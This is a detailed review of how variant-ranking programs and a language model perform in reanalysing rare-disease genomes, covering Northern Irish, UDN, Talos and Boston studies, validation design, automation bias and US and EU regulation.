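Northern Ireland recruited 440 people with undiagnosed rare diseases to the 100,000 Genomes Project. *A Novel Approach to Interrogating Whole Genome Sequencing Data* (Sonner, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports their outcomes up to July 2025. Gene panels led to a diagnosis for 62 patients (14.1%). The region's genetics laboratory then reanalysed the remaining patients' data with the ranker Exomiser and diagnosed another 27 (6.1%). Staff found chromosomal abnormalities in six more patients by other methods.

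### Two passes through the same genomes

In the first pass, the laboratory received only Tier 1 and Tier 2 variants, which lie in genes with strong evidence on the patient's panel. The referring doctor chose up to two that fitted the patient, and a team of doctors and scientists classified them under the ACMG/AMP and British rules. For 212 of the 440 patients, the pipeline produced only Tier 3 variants, so the first pass could not diagnose them.

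For the second pass, Genomics England released every variant it had detected. Exomiser's only role was to rank them, and the laboratory took the top five for each remaining patient. Staff gathered evidence by hand on how damaging each variant was likely to be before a clinical geneticist considered whether it could explain the symptoms. The team then classified the plausible variants, and Sanger sequencing confirmed the causal ones.

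| | Gene panels | Exomiser's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 440 | 378 |
| Diagnoses | 62 | 27 |
| Share of those analysed | 14.1% | 7.1% |
| Median days from enrolment to diagnosis | 644.5 | 1,766.5 |

Patients in the second group waited a median of 3.8 years between the negative first report and their diagnosis. This wait includes long periods when nobody was working on the case, so it is a poor guide to the effort involved. Sonner and colleagues call the second pass slow and labour-intensive but did not record staff hours. They expect newer tools that collect evidence automatically to speed it up.

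They also checked why the first pass had missed each of the 27 patients. In 23 cases, the gene was not green on the panel at the time. In one of these, staff had chosen the wrong panel because the description of the patient was incomplete. In two other cases, the inheritance filter had removed the variant. One of these variants was dominant and inherited from a father who seemed healthy because only some of his cells carried it. In the last two cases, the referring doctor had seen the right variant and not chosen it.

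Most of the gain therefore came from looking outside the panel. Some also came from the several years of research between the two passes, because some genes were rated green only after the first report. An updated panel would have caught those without any ranker. The Northern Irish design cannot separate the two effects, but an English pilot of the same project comes closer because it ran both methods on every patient at the same time. Sonner and colleagues report that panels diagnosed 14.8% of the pilot's patients and Exomiser added 6.1%. In Scotland, which also used two steps, the figures were 18.3% and 4.1%.

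Sonner and colleagues estimate that Exomiser's top five could have revealed 80 of the 89 single-gene diagnoses (89.9%), compared with the 62 (69.7%) that the panels found. This comparison favours Exomiser because the laboratory made 27 of those 80 diagnoses by reading Exomiser's top five, so they were certain to be counted. The 62 panel diagnoses are a fairer test. Exomiser placed 53 of them (85%, 95% confidence interval roughly 75% to 92%) in its top five. If the laboratory had relied on the top five alone, it would not have diagnosed the other nine patients.

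Even ranking the right variant in the top five shows only that a diagnosis was possible. Sonner and colleagues point out that somebody still has to recognise that variant, and two of their patients' doctors had already failed to do so with a much shorter list.

The Northern Irish staff did this work in Congenica, a commercial variant-review platform with Exomiser built in. Staff could sort by Exomiser's ranking or ignore it, because Genomics England prescribed no method for using it. The laboratory set its own rule of reading exactly five variants. A hospital that buys such a platform gets phenotype matching as an option and must decide how far down the list to read.

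### How much the settings matter

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network runs Exomiser on every participant, according to *ClinVar-based reanalysis in the UDN cohort*. At the time of that report, the network had evaluated 2,656 people and made 826 diagnoses. In *An optimized variant prioritization process for rare disease diagnostics* (2025), Cooperstein, Marwaha and colleagues used 386 of the network's diagnosed patients to test how Exomiser's settings affect its ranking. They also tested Genomiser, its sister program for non-coding variants.

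| Causal variant in the top ten | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, from genome sequencing | 49.7% | 85.5% |
| Coding, from exome sequencing | 67.3% | 88.2% |
| Non-coding, with Genomiser | 15.0% | 40.0% |

The tuned version compares the patient's symptoms only with human disease records and ignores the mouse, fish and protein data. It adds two newer programs for judging variants, AlphaMissense for changes to a protein and SpliceAI for changes to splicing. It also keeps variants with a frequency of up to 2%.

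Gene prioritisation also depends on the quality of the patient's record. The network's earlier data-entry forms came with terms about pregnancy and birth already filled in, so many records included them whether or not they were relevant. The researchers removed these terms in their later work on SimPheny.

If a laboratory runs Exomiser on genome data with the default settings, half of the coding diagnoses could thus fall outside the top ten, with no warning in the output. An outside comparison also used the default settings, and Exomiser ranked only 15% and 26% of diagnoses first in two sets of patients, according to the developers' reply, *Evaluation of phenotype-driven gene prioritization methods for Mendelian diseases*.

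The tuned figures may be somewhat optimistic for a new hospital, since the team appears to have chosen the settings and measured them on the same patients, but the 36-point gain is too large for that to explain most of it. The first two rows also cover only coding variants, which is a bigger limitation. When Cooperstein and colleagues later ran the tuned version on 557 diagnosed patients, 164 of the 579 causal genes (28%) did not appear anywhere in its list. Of these, 54 were missing because of large structural changes that were absent from the data files, and 50 involved non-coding variants, which Exomiser does not examine. Another 36 were missing because of errors in the family record, such as a mildly affected relative entered as healthy.

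### The diagnoses below fifth place

In Cipriani and colleagues' study of inherited eye disease, Exomiser ranked the causal variants in its top five for 94% of 134 patients. It ranked them lower for five patients (4%) and missed them entirely for three.

| Gene | Place | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *DHX38* | 7 | Exomiser's database did not yet include the disease |
| *POC1B* | 9 | The symptoms matched only partly, and no program had scored the variant |
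| *TRNT1* | 12 | The symptoms matched poorly |
| *COL9A3* | 39 | The inheritance pattern did not match the disease record |
| *RP1L1* | 42 | The inheritance pattern did not match the disease record |

The last two patients had variants that fitted recessive inheritance, but OMIM listed the diseases as dominant. Exomiser halves the phenotype score in that situation. For *COL9A3* the penalty was a mistake, because Orphanet lists a recessive form, but Exomiser did not check Orphanet for inheritance.

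Two of the three lost diagnoses came from errors made before Exomiser ran. The sequencing software had recorded a variant as present on only one of the two copies of the gene when no normal copy existed, so the inheritance filter removed it. A person found one of these errors by looking at the raw sequence data. For the third patient, Exomiser ranked the right gene first but picked only one of the two causal variants.

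The 94% also leaves out 12 diagnosed patients whose disease resulted from a deletion or duplication, which that version of Exomiser could not handle. If they count as misses, the top five contained the answer for 126 of 146 patients, or 86%. That is close to the 85% from the panel diagnoses in Northern Ireland, and it is a better guide than 94% for a laboratory deciding whether to review only the top five candidates. Newer versions can rank structural variants, so they should recover some of the 12.

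### A language model at Boston Children's Hospital

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in NEJM AI by researchers from OpenAI, Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital. They used o3 Deep Research, a language model that can search the literature, to re-examine 376 unsolved cases. Specialists had already discussed many of these cases and run them through several analysis pipelines.

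The model searched only variants that had already passed through filters, not the patients' whole genomes. For each case, the team gave it a table of these variants, along with HPO terms, details such as age and sex, and sometimes a doctor's notes. The table listed each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, its ClinVar classification and the quality of the signal in each family member. The team asked the model for the most plausible genetic cause and the evidence for it.

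At least two researchers reviewed each candidate variant under the ACMG/AMP criteria. The team counted a diagnosis only when the variant was pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a certified laboratory had confirmed it, and doctors had told the family.

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
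| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

Someone outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team reviewed. These seven are good evidence that the model can find the right answer, because the researchers did not know it. But better record sharing would have produced the same seven diagnoses without a model. The other 11 diagnoses were new, or 2.9% of the cases.

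Some of the successes would be difficult for an ordinary ranker. In one child with early psychosis, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. It proposed a missing segment, the 22q11.2 deletion, which was not in the table, and further sequencing confirmed it. In another case it named two genes, *LAMA2* and *FOXP1*, that together explained the patient's muscle and developmental problems, although it was prompted for a single cause. A woman whose muscle weakness began in childhood was diagnosed with a variant in *HSPB8* just before her 28th birthday. Her disease did not perfectly match the best-known disorders of that gene, so a program that scores symptoms against disease records might have ranked it low.

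Before turning to the unsolved cases, the team had tested the model on solved ones, running each case twice. It found the right gene and variant both times in 48 of 51 cases with various rare diseases, and the right diagnosis both times in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In a third set of 15 genomes, it named the right gene every time and both causal variants in 12. The team used these cases to develop the prompts, so the model would probably do worse on new solved cases.

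The model also produced a confidence score in each run. The lower score from each pair of runs averaged 85.6 for cases the model got right both times and 42.1 for those it got wrong or could not answer. The scores were not calibrated probabilities, and the team used them only to decide which candidates to examine first.

A score that works well on solved cases can be much less reliable on unsolved ones. Suppose that 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers get a high score. In the two larger solved sets, the model was right in 86% of cases, so a high-scoring answer would be right 98% of the time. If only 4.8% of its answers are right in unsolved cases, as the yield there suggests, a high-scoring answer would be right only 31% of the time. Reviewers could also see the scores while judging the candidates, so they may have judged high-scoring answers more favourably.

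OpenAI says the researchers did not measure time saved, cost, clinicians' effort, the workload from false positives, or changes in care. Without the false-positive workload, the value of the 18 diagnoses is hard to judge. If the model suggested one cause for every patient, reviewers had about 20 unconfirmed suggestions for each diagnosis. The true figure may be much lower, because the model could also answer that the cause was unknown. The study also had no comparison group. Rerunning Exomiser with a current database might have found some of the same variants, several of which public databases already listed as pathogenic. The model is no longer current, and OpenAI did not test its newer models on these cases.

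### Reanalysis as a routine

Reanalysing old data can yield new diagnoses even without a new kind of software. *Reanalysis of genomic data in rare disease* cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which reanalysis diagnosed 10% of previously undiagnosed patients (95% confidence interval 6% to 13%) after about two years. A ranker or language model that diagnoses a further 5% of a group of old cases has therefore not necessarily outperformed conventional reanalysis, although heavily studied patients are harder to diagnose.

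The largest test of Exomiser for reanalysing unsolved cases covered 24,015 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project. *Efficient reinterpretation of rare disease cases using Exomiser* (Vestito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2024) reports new diagnoses for 463 of them, or 2%. In 330 of these, the project's first analysis had detected the causal variant but set it aside because its gene was not on the patient's panel. For 205 of the 330, researchers already knew that the gene caused the disease. As in the Northern Irish result, but on a much larger scale, narrow panels had led to missed diagnoses that were possible at the time.

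The yield was low partly because the team looked only at small coding variants with strong evidence and skipped any that doctors had previously rejected.

Vestito and colleagues also tried to limit later rounds of analysis to what had changed. They ran Exomiser on the same patients with an older and a newer database, and flagged a gene if its variant score was above 0.8 and its human phenotype score had risen by 0.2. A rise of that size usually means that somebody has published a new link between the gene and a disease. In 37 patients whose diagnoses depended on such links, this method flagged 54 candidates, of which 31 were correct. When they also required Exomiser's automatic version of the ACMG/AMP criteria to class the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, precision rose from 57% to 88% and recall fell from 84% to 82%.

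All 37 patients had a diagnosis that could be found, and the team chose the thresholds using the same patients. The 88% precision corresponds to about 30 right candidates and four wrong ones, or roughly one wrong candidate for every nine patients. At that rate, 24,015 unsolved patients would produce some 2,600 wrong candidates. If 2% of those patients had a diagnosis that could be found, the method would find about 390 of them, so only about one flagged candidate in eight would be right. Four errors are too few for a firm estimate, but precision would certainly be much lower than 88%.

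Talos, an open-source program from Australian and American researchers, does this kind of reanalysis every month. According to Microsoft's *Talos*, an account by two of the program's developers, it combines information from PanelApp Australia, a database of disease genes, and ClinVar with the family's inheritance pattern and, when available, the patient's phenotype. Each later run shows analysts only variants whose evidence has changed. Talos is therefore closer to an automated filter than to a phenotype ranker.

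The developers first tested Talos on data from 1,089 patients that experts had already analysed by hand. Among critically ill Australian children sequenced with both parents, it recovered 90% of the diagnoses it was designed to find, with a median of 1.3 candidates per family. In American families from the Rare Genomes Project, it recovered 47 of 54 (87%) with the same median. Many of the missed diagnoses were recessive variants with no supporting entry in ClinVar. Analysts had accepted these because the two variants lay on different copies of the gene, or because laboratory experiments showed that the variants were damaging.

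The developers also compared Talos with Exomiser. The two did about equally well when analysts read everything that Exomiser ranked, but Talos found significantly more when they read only Exomiser's top five results or its top result. This is another test in which the developers' own program did better. The programs found partly different variants, and Microsoft recommends using both.

Talos was then used on 4,735 undiagnosed people and led to 241 diagnoses in 238 of them, about 5%. New links between genes and diseases explained 32% of the diagnoses, new evidence about variants explained 22%, and better filtering or analysis explained 45%. More than half (59%) of the diagnoses from new gene links relied on links not yet in OMIM at the time, so a program that relies on OMIM would have missed them until the links were added.

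About 92% of the diagnoses came the first time Talos processed a group of patients. Over 29 monthly cycles, the later runs produced about one new variant per 200 patients each month, or 24 a month for a group of 4,735, and found about 19 diagnoses. If everyone had been enrolled from the start, that would mean about 35 variants per diagnosis, and fewer if they joined gradually. The main benefit was speed. On average, 32 days passed between new evidence appearing in a public database and the patient's diagnosis, whereas patients in Northern Ireland waited 3.8 years for the second look.

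Automation still leaves work for specialists. Solve-RD, a project of 37 expert centres across Europe, reanalysed data from 6,004 families. According to *Genomic reanalysis of a pan-European rare-disease resource yields new diagnoses*, 12.6% of the families received a diagnosis. Experts working on individual cases alongside the systematic reanalysis diagnosed 249 of these families, or a third.

### How often the shortlisted answers were wrong

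Vestito and colleagues come closest to showing what would happen without expert review, because they counted the candidates that reviewers rejected. They selected 725 candidates that Exomiser had automatically classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, all in patients with the hallmark features of the disease. Genomics England's clinical team then checked them.

| Reviewers' verdict | Candidates | Share |
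|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 463 | 64% |
| Variant of uncertain significance | 153 | 21% |
| Sequencing or software error, no real variant | 109 | 15% |

If a hospital had sent out these results without review, more than a third of the families would have received an unsupported diagnosis, and 109 would have been told about a variant that does not exist. These results were also the best candidates from 24,015 patients. Even if 10% of those patients had a diagnosis to find, at least nine in ten reports would be wrong if the hospital reported the first-ranked gene for every patient.

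SimPheny also performed worse on unsolved patients than on solved ones. On solved patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, about 82% of its high-confidence matches were right. Among 1,447 unsolved patients, it produced 18 such matches. Reviewers have confirmed eight and rejected one. The other nine are unresolved, and some of them involve variants that ClinVar lists as benign or likely benign. Of the eight confirmed matches, five were diagnoses that the network's doctors had already made but not yet entered in the database, and a sixth was a tentative diagnosis.

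The other two confirmed matches were for one patient with a bone disease and pointed to the gene *RPL13*. The laboratory had reported on the family's genome before researchers linked that gene to the disease. After SimPheny flagged the gene, doctors tested the family and found the variant in the patient and four affected relatives, but not in a healthy sibling. Adding public case collections to the reference patients raised the number of high-confidence matches from 18 to 192, so reviewers have many more to check.

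An earlier Solve-RD search covered only rare variants that databases already listed as pathogenic. *Solving patients with rare diseases through programmatic reanalysis of genome-phenome data* reports that the search solved 120 cases, about one in five of those it prioritised, with others still under investigation. Even a variant already listed as pathogenic often did not lead to a diagnosis.

These studies can count added diagnoses because a laboratory confirmed each one, and missed diagnoses when another method later found them. They do not measure harm, because experts checked the programs' suggestions before anyone told a family. A wrong diagnosis may come to light only years later, for example when a relative without the variant falls ill, and none of the studies followed families for that long.

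Evidence of savings is also indirect. *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients* reports that the commercial program Moon reduced the median number of variants listed per child from 121 to 11 in 48 children. Vestito and colleagues estimate that their method would cut review from more than an hour per case to minutes, but they based this on typical reading times and did not time anyone. Microsoft gives actual costs for Talos, about $11 to prepare the data of 1,000 genomes and a few cents for each monthly run, but these cover only computing, not the analysts' time, which Talos's developers regard as the bottleneck.

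## Validation and oversight needed before these tools are used alone

A developer might claim that a ranking program shortens the list an expert has to read, names the causal gene, or replaces the expert. Most published tests evaluate only whether the program shortens the list.

| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortens the list | The causal variant ranks above the place where the analyst stops | Recall at that place among the hospital's own diagnosed patients, and measured reading time |
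| Names the gene | A named gene is nearly always right, even when many patients have no findable diagnosis | The share of named genes that prove right among all patients tested |
| Replaces the reviewer | Families do at least as well without an expert as with one | A comparison with standard practice that follows patients for years |

A hospital can check the claim about shorter lists with data it already has, by running the program on past patients who were diagnosed by other methods and counting how often the causal variant ranks above the planned cutoff. If the variant ranks above the cutoff in all of 300 patients, the program's true miss rate is probably below 1%, because a program that missed 1% of diagnoses would get through 300 patients without a miss only about 5% of the time. The hospital also has to time its analysts, which few studies have done.

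Testing a tool on past diagnoses cannot support a claim that it can identify a patient's causal gene, because those cases exclude the patients, usually the majority, for whom any named gene would be wrong.

Replacing the reviewer is even harder, because reviewers do work that a ranking score does not measure. They reject sequencing errors, notice when a patient has a second disease, and decide when the evidence is too weak to report. A program could name the right gene as often as an expert does and still issue more incorrect reports.

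### A study of consecutive patients

To test the two stronger claims, a study would enrol every patient referred for sequencing at several hospitals over a year or so, including those who turn out to have no genetic disease. Doctors would record each patient's phenotype at referral, and the researchers would lock that record before anyone saw the DNA results. Otherwise, doctors who know the results may selectively record findings that fit them.

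The program and the experts would then assess the same patients separately, and the experts would sign their conclusions before seeing the program's answer. No family would receive a result that an expert had not checked. This would show how the program would have performed on its own, without exposing any patient to its unchecked results. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients and a program that may decline to answer.

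| Experts' own conclusion | Patients | Program right | Program wrong | Program declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 300 | 255 | 10 | 35 |
| No diagnosis | 700 | 15 | 40 | 645 |

A retrospective benchmark would contain only the 300 patients whom the experts diagnosed. For those patients, the program gave 265 answers, and 96% were right. Over all 1,000 patients, it gave 320 answers, and 84% were right. Used alone, it would have diagnosed 270 patients correctly, a yield of 27% against the experts' 30%, and given 50 families a wrong diagnosis. It would have missed 45 diagnoses that the experts made. But it also found 15 that they missed, so experts who checked its answers could have made 315 correct diagnoses.

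The number of mistakes a program can make and still pass a validation study depends on the study's standard. For example, a study of 320 answers can show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the program's answers are wrong only if the program makes at most nine mistakes.

Missed diagnoses take longer to count. At the end of the year, 685 of these patients would still have no diagnosis, and nobody would know how many of them could have been diagnosed. If later reanalysis solved 10% of these cases, as it has in other groups after about two years, it would add roughly 70 diagnoses. The study should therefore re-examine all patients after two or three years, including those already diagnosed, because some diagnoses may have been found to be wrong by then.

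This paired design cannot measure reviewer time or changes in care, because the experts do all their usual work anyway. Measuring those outcomes needs a randomised trial in which some patients get standard practice and others get the program first, with an expert check before any result goes out. Researchers would record the hours spent on both right and wrong leads, and whether the answer changed a treatment, a referral or a further test. Following the Boston study, OpenAI calls for a similar comparison covering yield, time to a candidate, clinicians' effort, false positives, cost and effects on care. Chen and colleagues say that a randomised trial within routine care could take years, because eligible patients are scarce. This would be less of an obstacle for a national sequencing service than for a single hospital.

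### Results for each group of patients

Overall accuracy can hide poor performance in some groups, so the study should report accuracy by disease rarity, ancestry and number of recorded findings. It should also make a special effort to recruit patients from small groups. If 6% of the 1,000 patients came from one under-represented population, the program would give about 19 answers for them. Even if all 19 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 15%. The rarest diseases would require far more patients, with the earlier estimate being 26,600 for a modest 80% guarantee.

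The study must also report the share of each group that gets an answer, because a confidence rule can withhold answers from everyone with a very short record, as the retriever's rule did.

Before the study starts, the researchers should fix the rule for when the program declines to answer. The rule might allow an answer only if there is a minimum gap between the first two scores, at least five findings, DNA from both parents, and a variant already classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. *One Score, Two Decisions* assumes a mild form of declining, in which the program does not endorse its first candidate but still shows the rest of the list.

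### Fixed versions and repeat tests

A validation study's results apply only to the version of the tool it tested. For a ranker, the version includes the program, its settings and the dates of its databases. Bridges and colleagues want benchmarks to document all of these, along with each step that prepares the data. For a language model, the version also includes the prompt, and OpenAI recommends versioned prompts, checks on references and audit logs. If the model searches the live web, its sources can't be fixed in advance, so the log should keep a copy of each one it used.

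A frozen version goes out of date as researchers link more genes to diseases. New links of this kind accounted for about a third of the diagnoses produced by Talos, the monthly reanalysis program. Hospitals will need to update, and each update could change the results. The simplest check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored patient data and review every patient whose result changed. If an update gained 12 diagnoses and lost four, the total would rise by eight, but an analyst should still find out why the four were lost.

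Stored test cases become easier to solve as the databases add their variants, so each repeat test needs some recent patients whose variants are not yet listed. PhEval, the benchmark by Bridges and colleagues, can automate much of this testing. It runs each program in a documented way, converts the results to one format, and can scramble the patients' HPO terms to test how well the program performs when symptoms are poorly described.

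### Trials under way

No trial of this kind seems to have been published or registered. The nearest registered study is NCT07625436, led by Peking Union Medical College Hospital. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence for Rare Disease Diagnosis* describes a plan for 150 doctors to each diagnose some cases with the hospital's AI system and others without any generative AI. The system suggests diagnoses, plans tests and interprets variants. Experts who do not know which cases had AI help will mark the answers.

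The cases in Syfrah (2026) come from real clinics and include common diseases as well as rare ones, which is an improvement on most benchmarks, but all of them already have a confirmed diagnosis. The main outcome is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the doctor's first three. Other outcomes include time per case, workload and the quality of the test plan, but none of those listed is an outcome for patients. The researchers planned to finish collecting the main results on 1 December 2026 and to close the study in June 2027. The study should show whether the system helps doctors, but it does not test the system alone.

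CGTN (2026) reports that more than 600 medical institutions had already registered on DeepRare's online platform by February 2026, and that its developers planned to validate the tool on 20,000 real cases. That many cases would be enough to measure accuracy even in fairly small groups of patients, provided that the developers enrol patients consecutively and finalise the recorded symptoms before diagnosis.

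### What the present safeguards catch

Laboratories now rely on expert classification under the ACMG/AMP criteria, confirmation in an accredited laboratory, and genetic counselling. Each catches errors that the others miss. Among the 725 Exomiser candidates that Genomics England's team reviewed, a repeat test by another method would have removed the 109 that were not real variants, but it would also have confirmed that the 153 variants of uncertain significance were real. Without expert classification, those 153 would have made up about a quarter of the remaining 616 reports.

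Confirmation on a fresh sample also catches swapped blood tubes, which no ranking program can detect.

A genetic counsellor explains what the test might find before it is done, and what the result means for the patient's relatives afterwards. Following up with relatives can also expose a wrong diagnosis. If a variant is thought to cause severe disease in everyone who carries it, but a healthy grandfather carries it, the laboratory has to reassess whether it caused the patient's disease.

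### How a wrong diagnosis affects a family

*One Score, Two Decisions* identifies unnecessary testing and counselling as the consequences of a confident error. The effects on a family can go much further, because relatives make decisions based on the result.

Suppose a child has a recessive disease caused by gene A, but the laboratory blames two harmless variants in gene B, one from each parent. The parents want another child and ask for a prenatal test, which looks for both gene B variants. If both parents carry a disease-causing variant in gene A and the two genes are inherited independently, an average of 4 in 16 pregnancies will be affected. The test will miss 3 of those 4 and wrongly flag 3 of the 12 unaffected pregnancies.

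| Prenatal result | Pregnancies | Fetus really has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both gene B variants, reported as affected | 4 | 1 |
| Any other result, reported as unaffected | 12 | 3 |

The test misses three of the four affected pregnancies. Three of the four it reports as affected are unaffected, and the parents might end one of them because of the result. Choosing embryos by the same test would leave the risk of disease at 1 in 4, the same as with no test.

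An error about inheritance can be just as serious even if no one tests a later pregnancy. If the laboratory attributes a recessive disease to a de novo variant, the parents will hear that the risk to their next child is close to zero when it is 1 in 4. The opposite mistake may lead a couple to give up on having more children unnecessarily.

Testing relatives can extend the error to more of the family. Suppose a laboratory wrongly attributes a patient's dominant heart disease to a harmless variant that she inherited from her mother. If the mother has three siblings, and they have six children between them, on average three of these nine relatives will carry the variant. They may have years of unnecessary heart scans, while a relative with the disease-causing variant goes unmonitored.

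After a wrong diagnosis, the patient's case counts as solved. Reanalysis programmes mostly look at unsolved cases, so the correct diagnosis may never be found.

A phenotype-only ranker cannot lead to testing of relatives on its own, since it gives the laboratory no variant to look for. Its errors cause harm when they lead to a wrong decision, such as testing the wrong gene or treating the wrong disease. A negative single-gene test delays the diagnosis, though it also shows that the suggested gene was probably wrong.

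### How clinicians use a program's answers

Keeping an expert involved helps only if the expert can reject a wrong suggestion. A trial of RaDaR suggests that this is difficult, because doctors using the program were confident in their wrong answers far more often than doctors with only an internet search. Chen and colleagues found that the gap between each doctor's confidence and accuracy averaged 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it. The doctors still rated RaDaR as more helpful than internet search, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether it is safe.

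One remedy is for the program to withhold its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 American hospital clinicians, using cases of sudden breathing failure rather than rare disease. Each clinician read nine cases drawn from 45 real patients and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur together.

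Clinicians had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, half of them saw all of an AI model's predictions, while the other half saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong ones. The researchers could withhold every wrong prediction because they knew the right answers. They also withheld a few correct ones, because a real system would make such mistakes. The table covers only the conditions for which predictions were withheld from the second group.

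| | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to give more unneeded treatment and to miss more needed treatment. Withholding those predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its baseline level, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. All the clinicians in the withholding group had ticked a box to confirm that the model might still have predicted the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent anyway, or that the visible predictions drew attention away from conditions whose predictions were withheld.

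The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop from 62%. It cannot explain the difference between the two AI groups, which the researchers formed at random. The confidence intervals are wide, and the study did not formally test that difference.

Experience with decision-support software may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, withholding raised missed treatments by only 2 percentage points over their unaided level, compared with 13 points for the other 181. But the experienced group also had more doctors and fewer nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so something other than experience could explain the gap.

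Other evidence is more favourable to withholding predictions. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, report that a second model which suppresses poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. They were concerned that predictions may be less accurate for some groups of patients. The two results are compatible, since Jabbour and colleagues also found that people made better decisions when predictions were withheld than when wrong predictions were shown. The two papers differ on how safe it is to assume that people will ignore the absence of a prediction.

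An analyst who sees "no confident answer" from a gene-ranking tool may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find, because that is true of many patients. Showing the ranked list without endorsing the first gene might avoid this problem, but nobody seems to have tested it with analysts. Yu (2025), writing on rare blood diseases, also warns that biased output from language models may mislead clinicians.

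### American rules

The United States regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's final guidance on that exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text of 29 January. The guidance is not binding. Software escapes device rules if it meets four conditions:

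- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring instruments.
- It works on ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without directing the decision.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation.

A phenotype-only ranker that offers a doctor a list of possible diseases can meet all four criteria. Its developer would have to describe the method, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and the output should flag missing information. The FDA gives the example of a mammography program that fails because doctors cannot tell which patients its developers tested it on. A language model could fail for a similar reason if doctors cannot see where its answer came from.

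The FDA says it will not enforce device rules against a program that names a single disease from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, if other diagnoses are highly improbable and a professional makes the final decision. Symptoms rarely point that strongly to one gene, although those of cystinosis come close.

The exemption no longer applies once the program works alone. Software is a device if it replaces a professional's judgement or gives its recommendations to patients or parents. Software for urgent decisions is also a device, because a doctor has no time to check its reasoning. A symptom ranker meant for critically ill newborns would therefore probably be a device even with a doctor at the bedside.

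A combined ranker fails the first condition even if an expert reviews its results, because the guidance treats a file of a patient's variants as a pattern from a measuring instrument. Software that interprets the file is therefore a device. PhenoKG and SimPheny may also count as devices when they rank a shortlist drawn from the patient's DNA. A company that sold a combined ranker for use without expert review would normally need the FDA's permission first, with evidence for that use.

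A laboratory that builds a ranker into its own test faces different rules. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have treated most laboratory-developed tests as medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) describes the rule as a sharp break with the agency's practice of leaving such tests alone, made after Congress had declined to pass a law regulating them. A federal court struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, and the FDA restored the earlier wording that September, according to the FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*. These laboratories are regulated mainly under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which set standards for staff and the quality of testing. CLIA does not require approval of a test's ability to diagnose disease before the test is used on patients.

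The same ranking method could need FDA permission when a company sells it but not when a laboratory writes it for its own use. The first bill in Congress on the subject since the ruling, introduced on 19 May 2026, would confirm that CMS, the agency that runs CLIA, oversees tests that laboratories develop for their own use, instead of the FDA (Covington, *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026*, 2026). It would also create a public database of how well each test performs and how its laboratory validated it (ASCP, *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests*, 2026). A hospital could then check whether anyone had tested a ranking method on patients like its own.

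The FDA is still preparing rules for language models. In August it asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices before and after they go on sale (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the agency's discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A combined ranker used without review would rate high on both, while a program that suggests diseases to a doctor would rate lower on independence. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency intends to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

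Responsibility for errors is also in dispute. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for the safety of generative AI medical devices, because developers are best placed to evaluate them. Settling who is responsible becomes more pressing if no expert signs the result.

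### European and British rules

The European Union has no exemption as broad as the American one. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a phenotype-only ranker that informs diagnosis is normally a device that an independent body must assess before sale. A combined ranker interprets a test on a blood sample, so it comes under the separate In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which places human genetic tests in its second-highest risk class and also requires independent assessment. The manufacturer must show that the test gives correct results in its intended patients. For a ranker used without human review, that should mean evidence much like the consecutive-patient study. Hospitals may make and use their own tests under lighter conditions, but they cannot sell them.

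The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in devices that need independent assessment. Developers must keep logs, manage the quality of their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. Using a gene ranker without human review would be hard to reconcile with the oversight requirement. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems. For AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices, it postponed them to August 2028.

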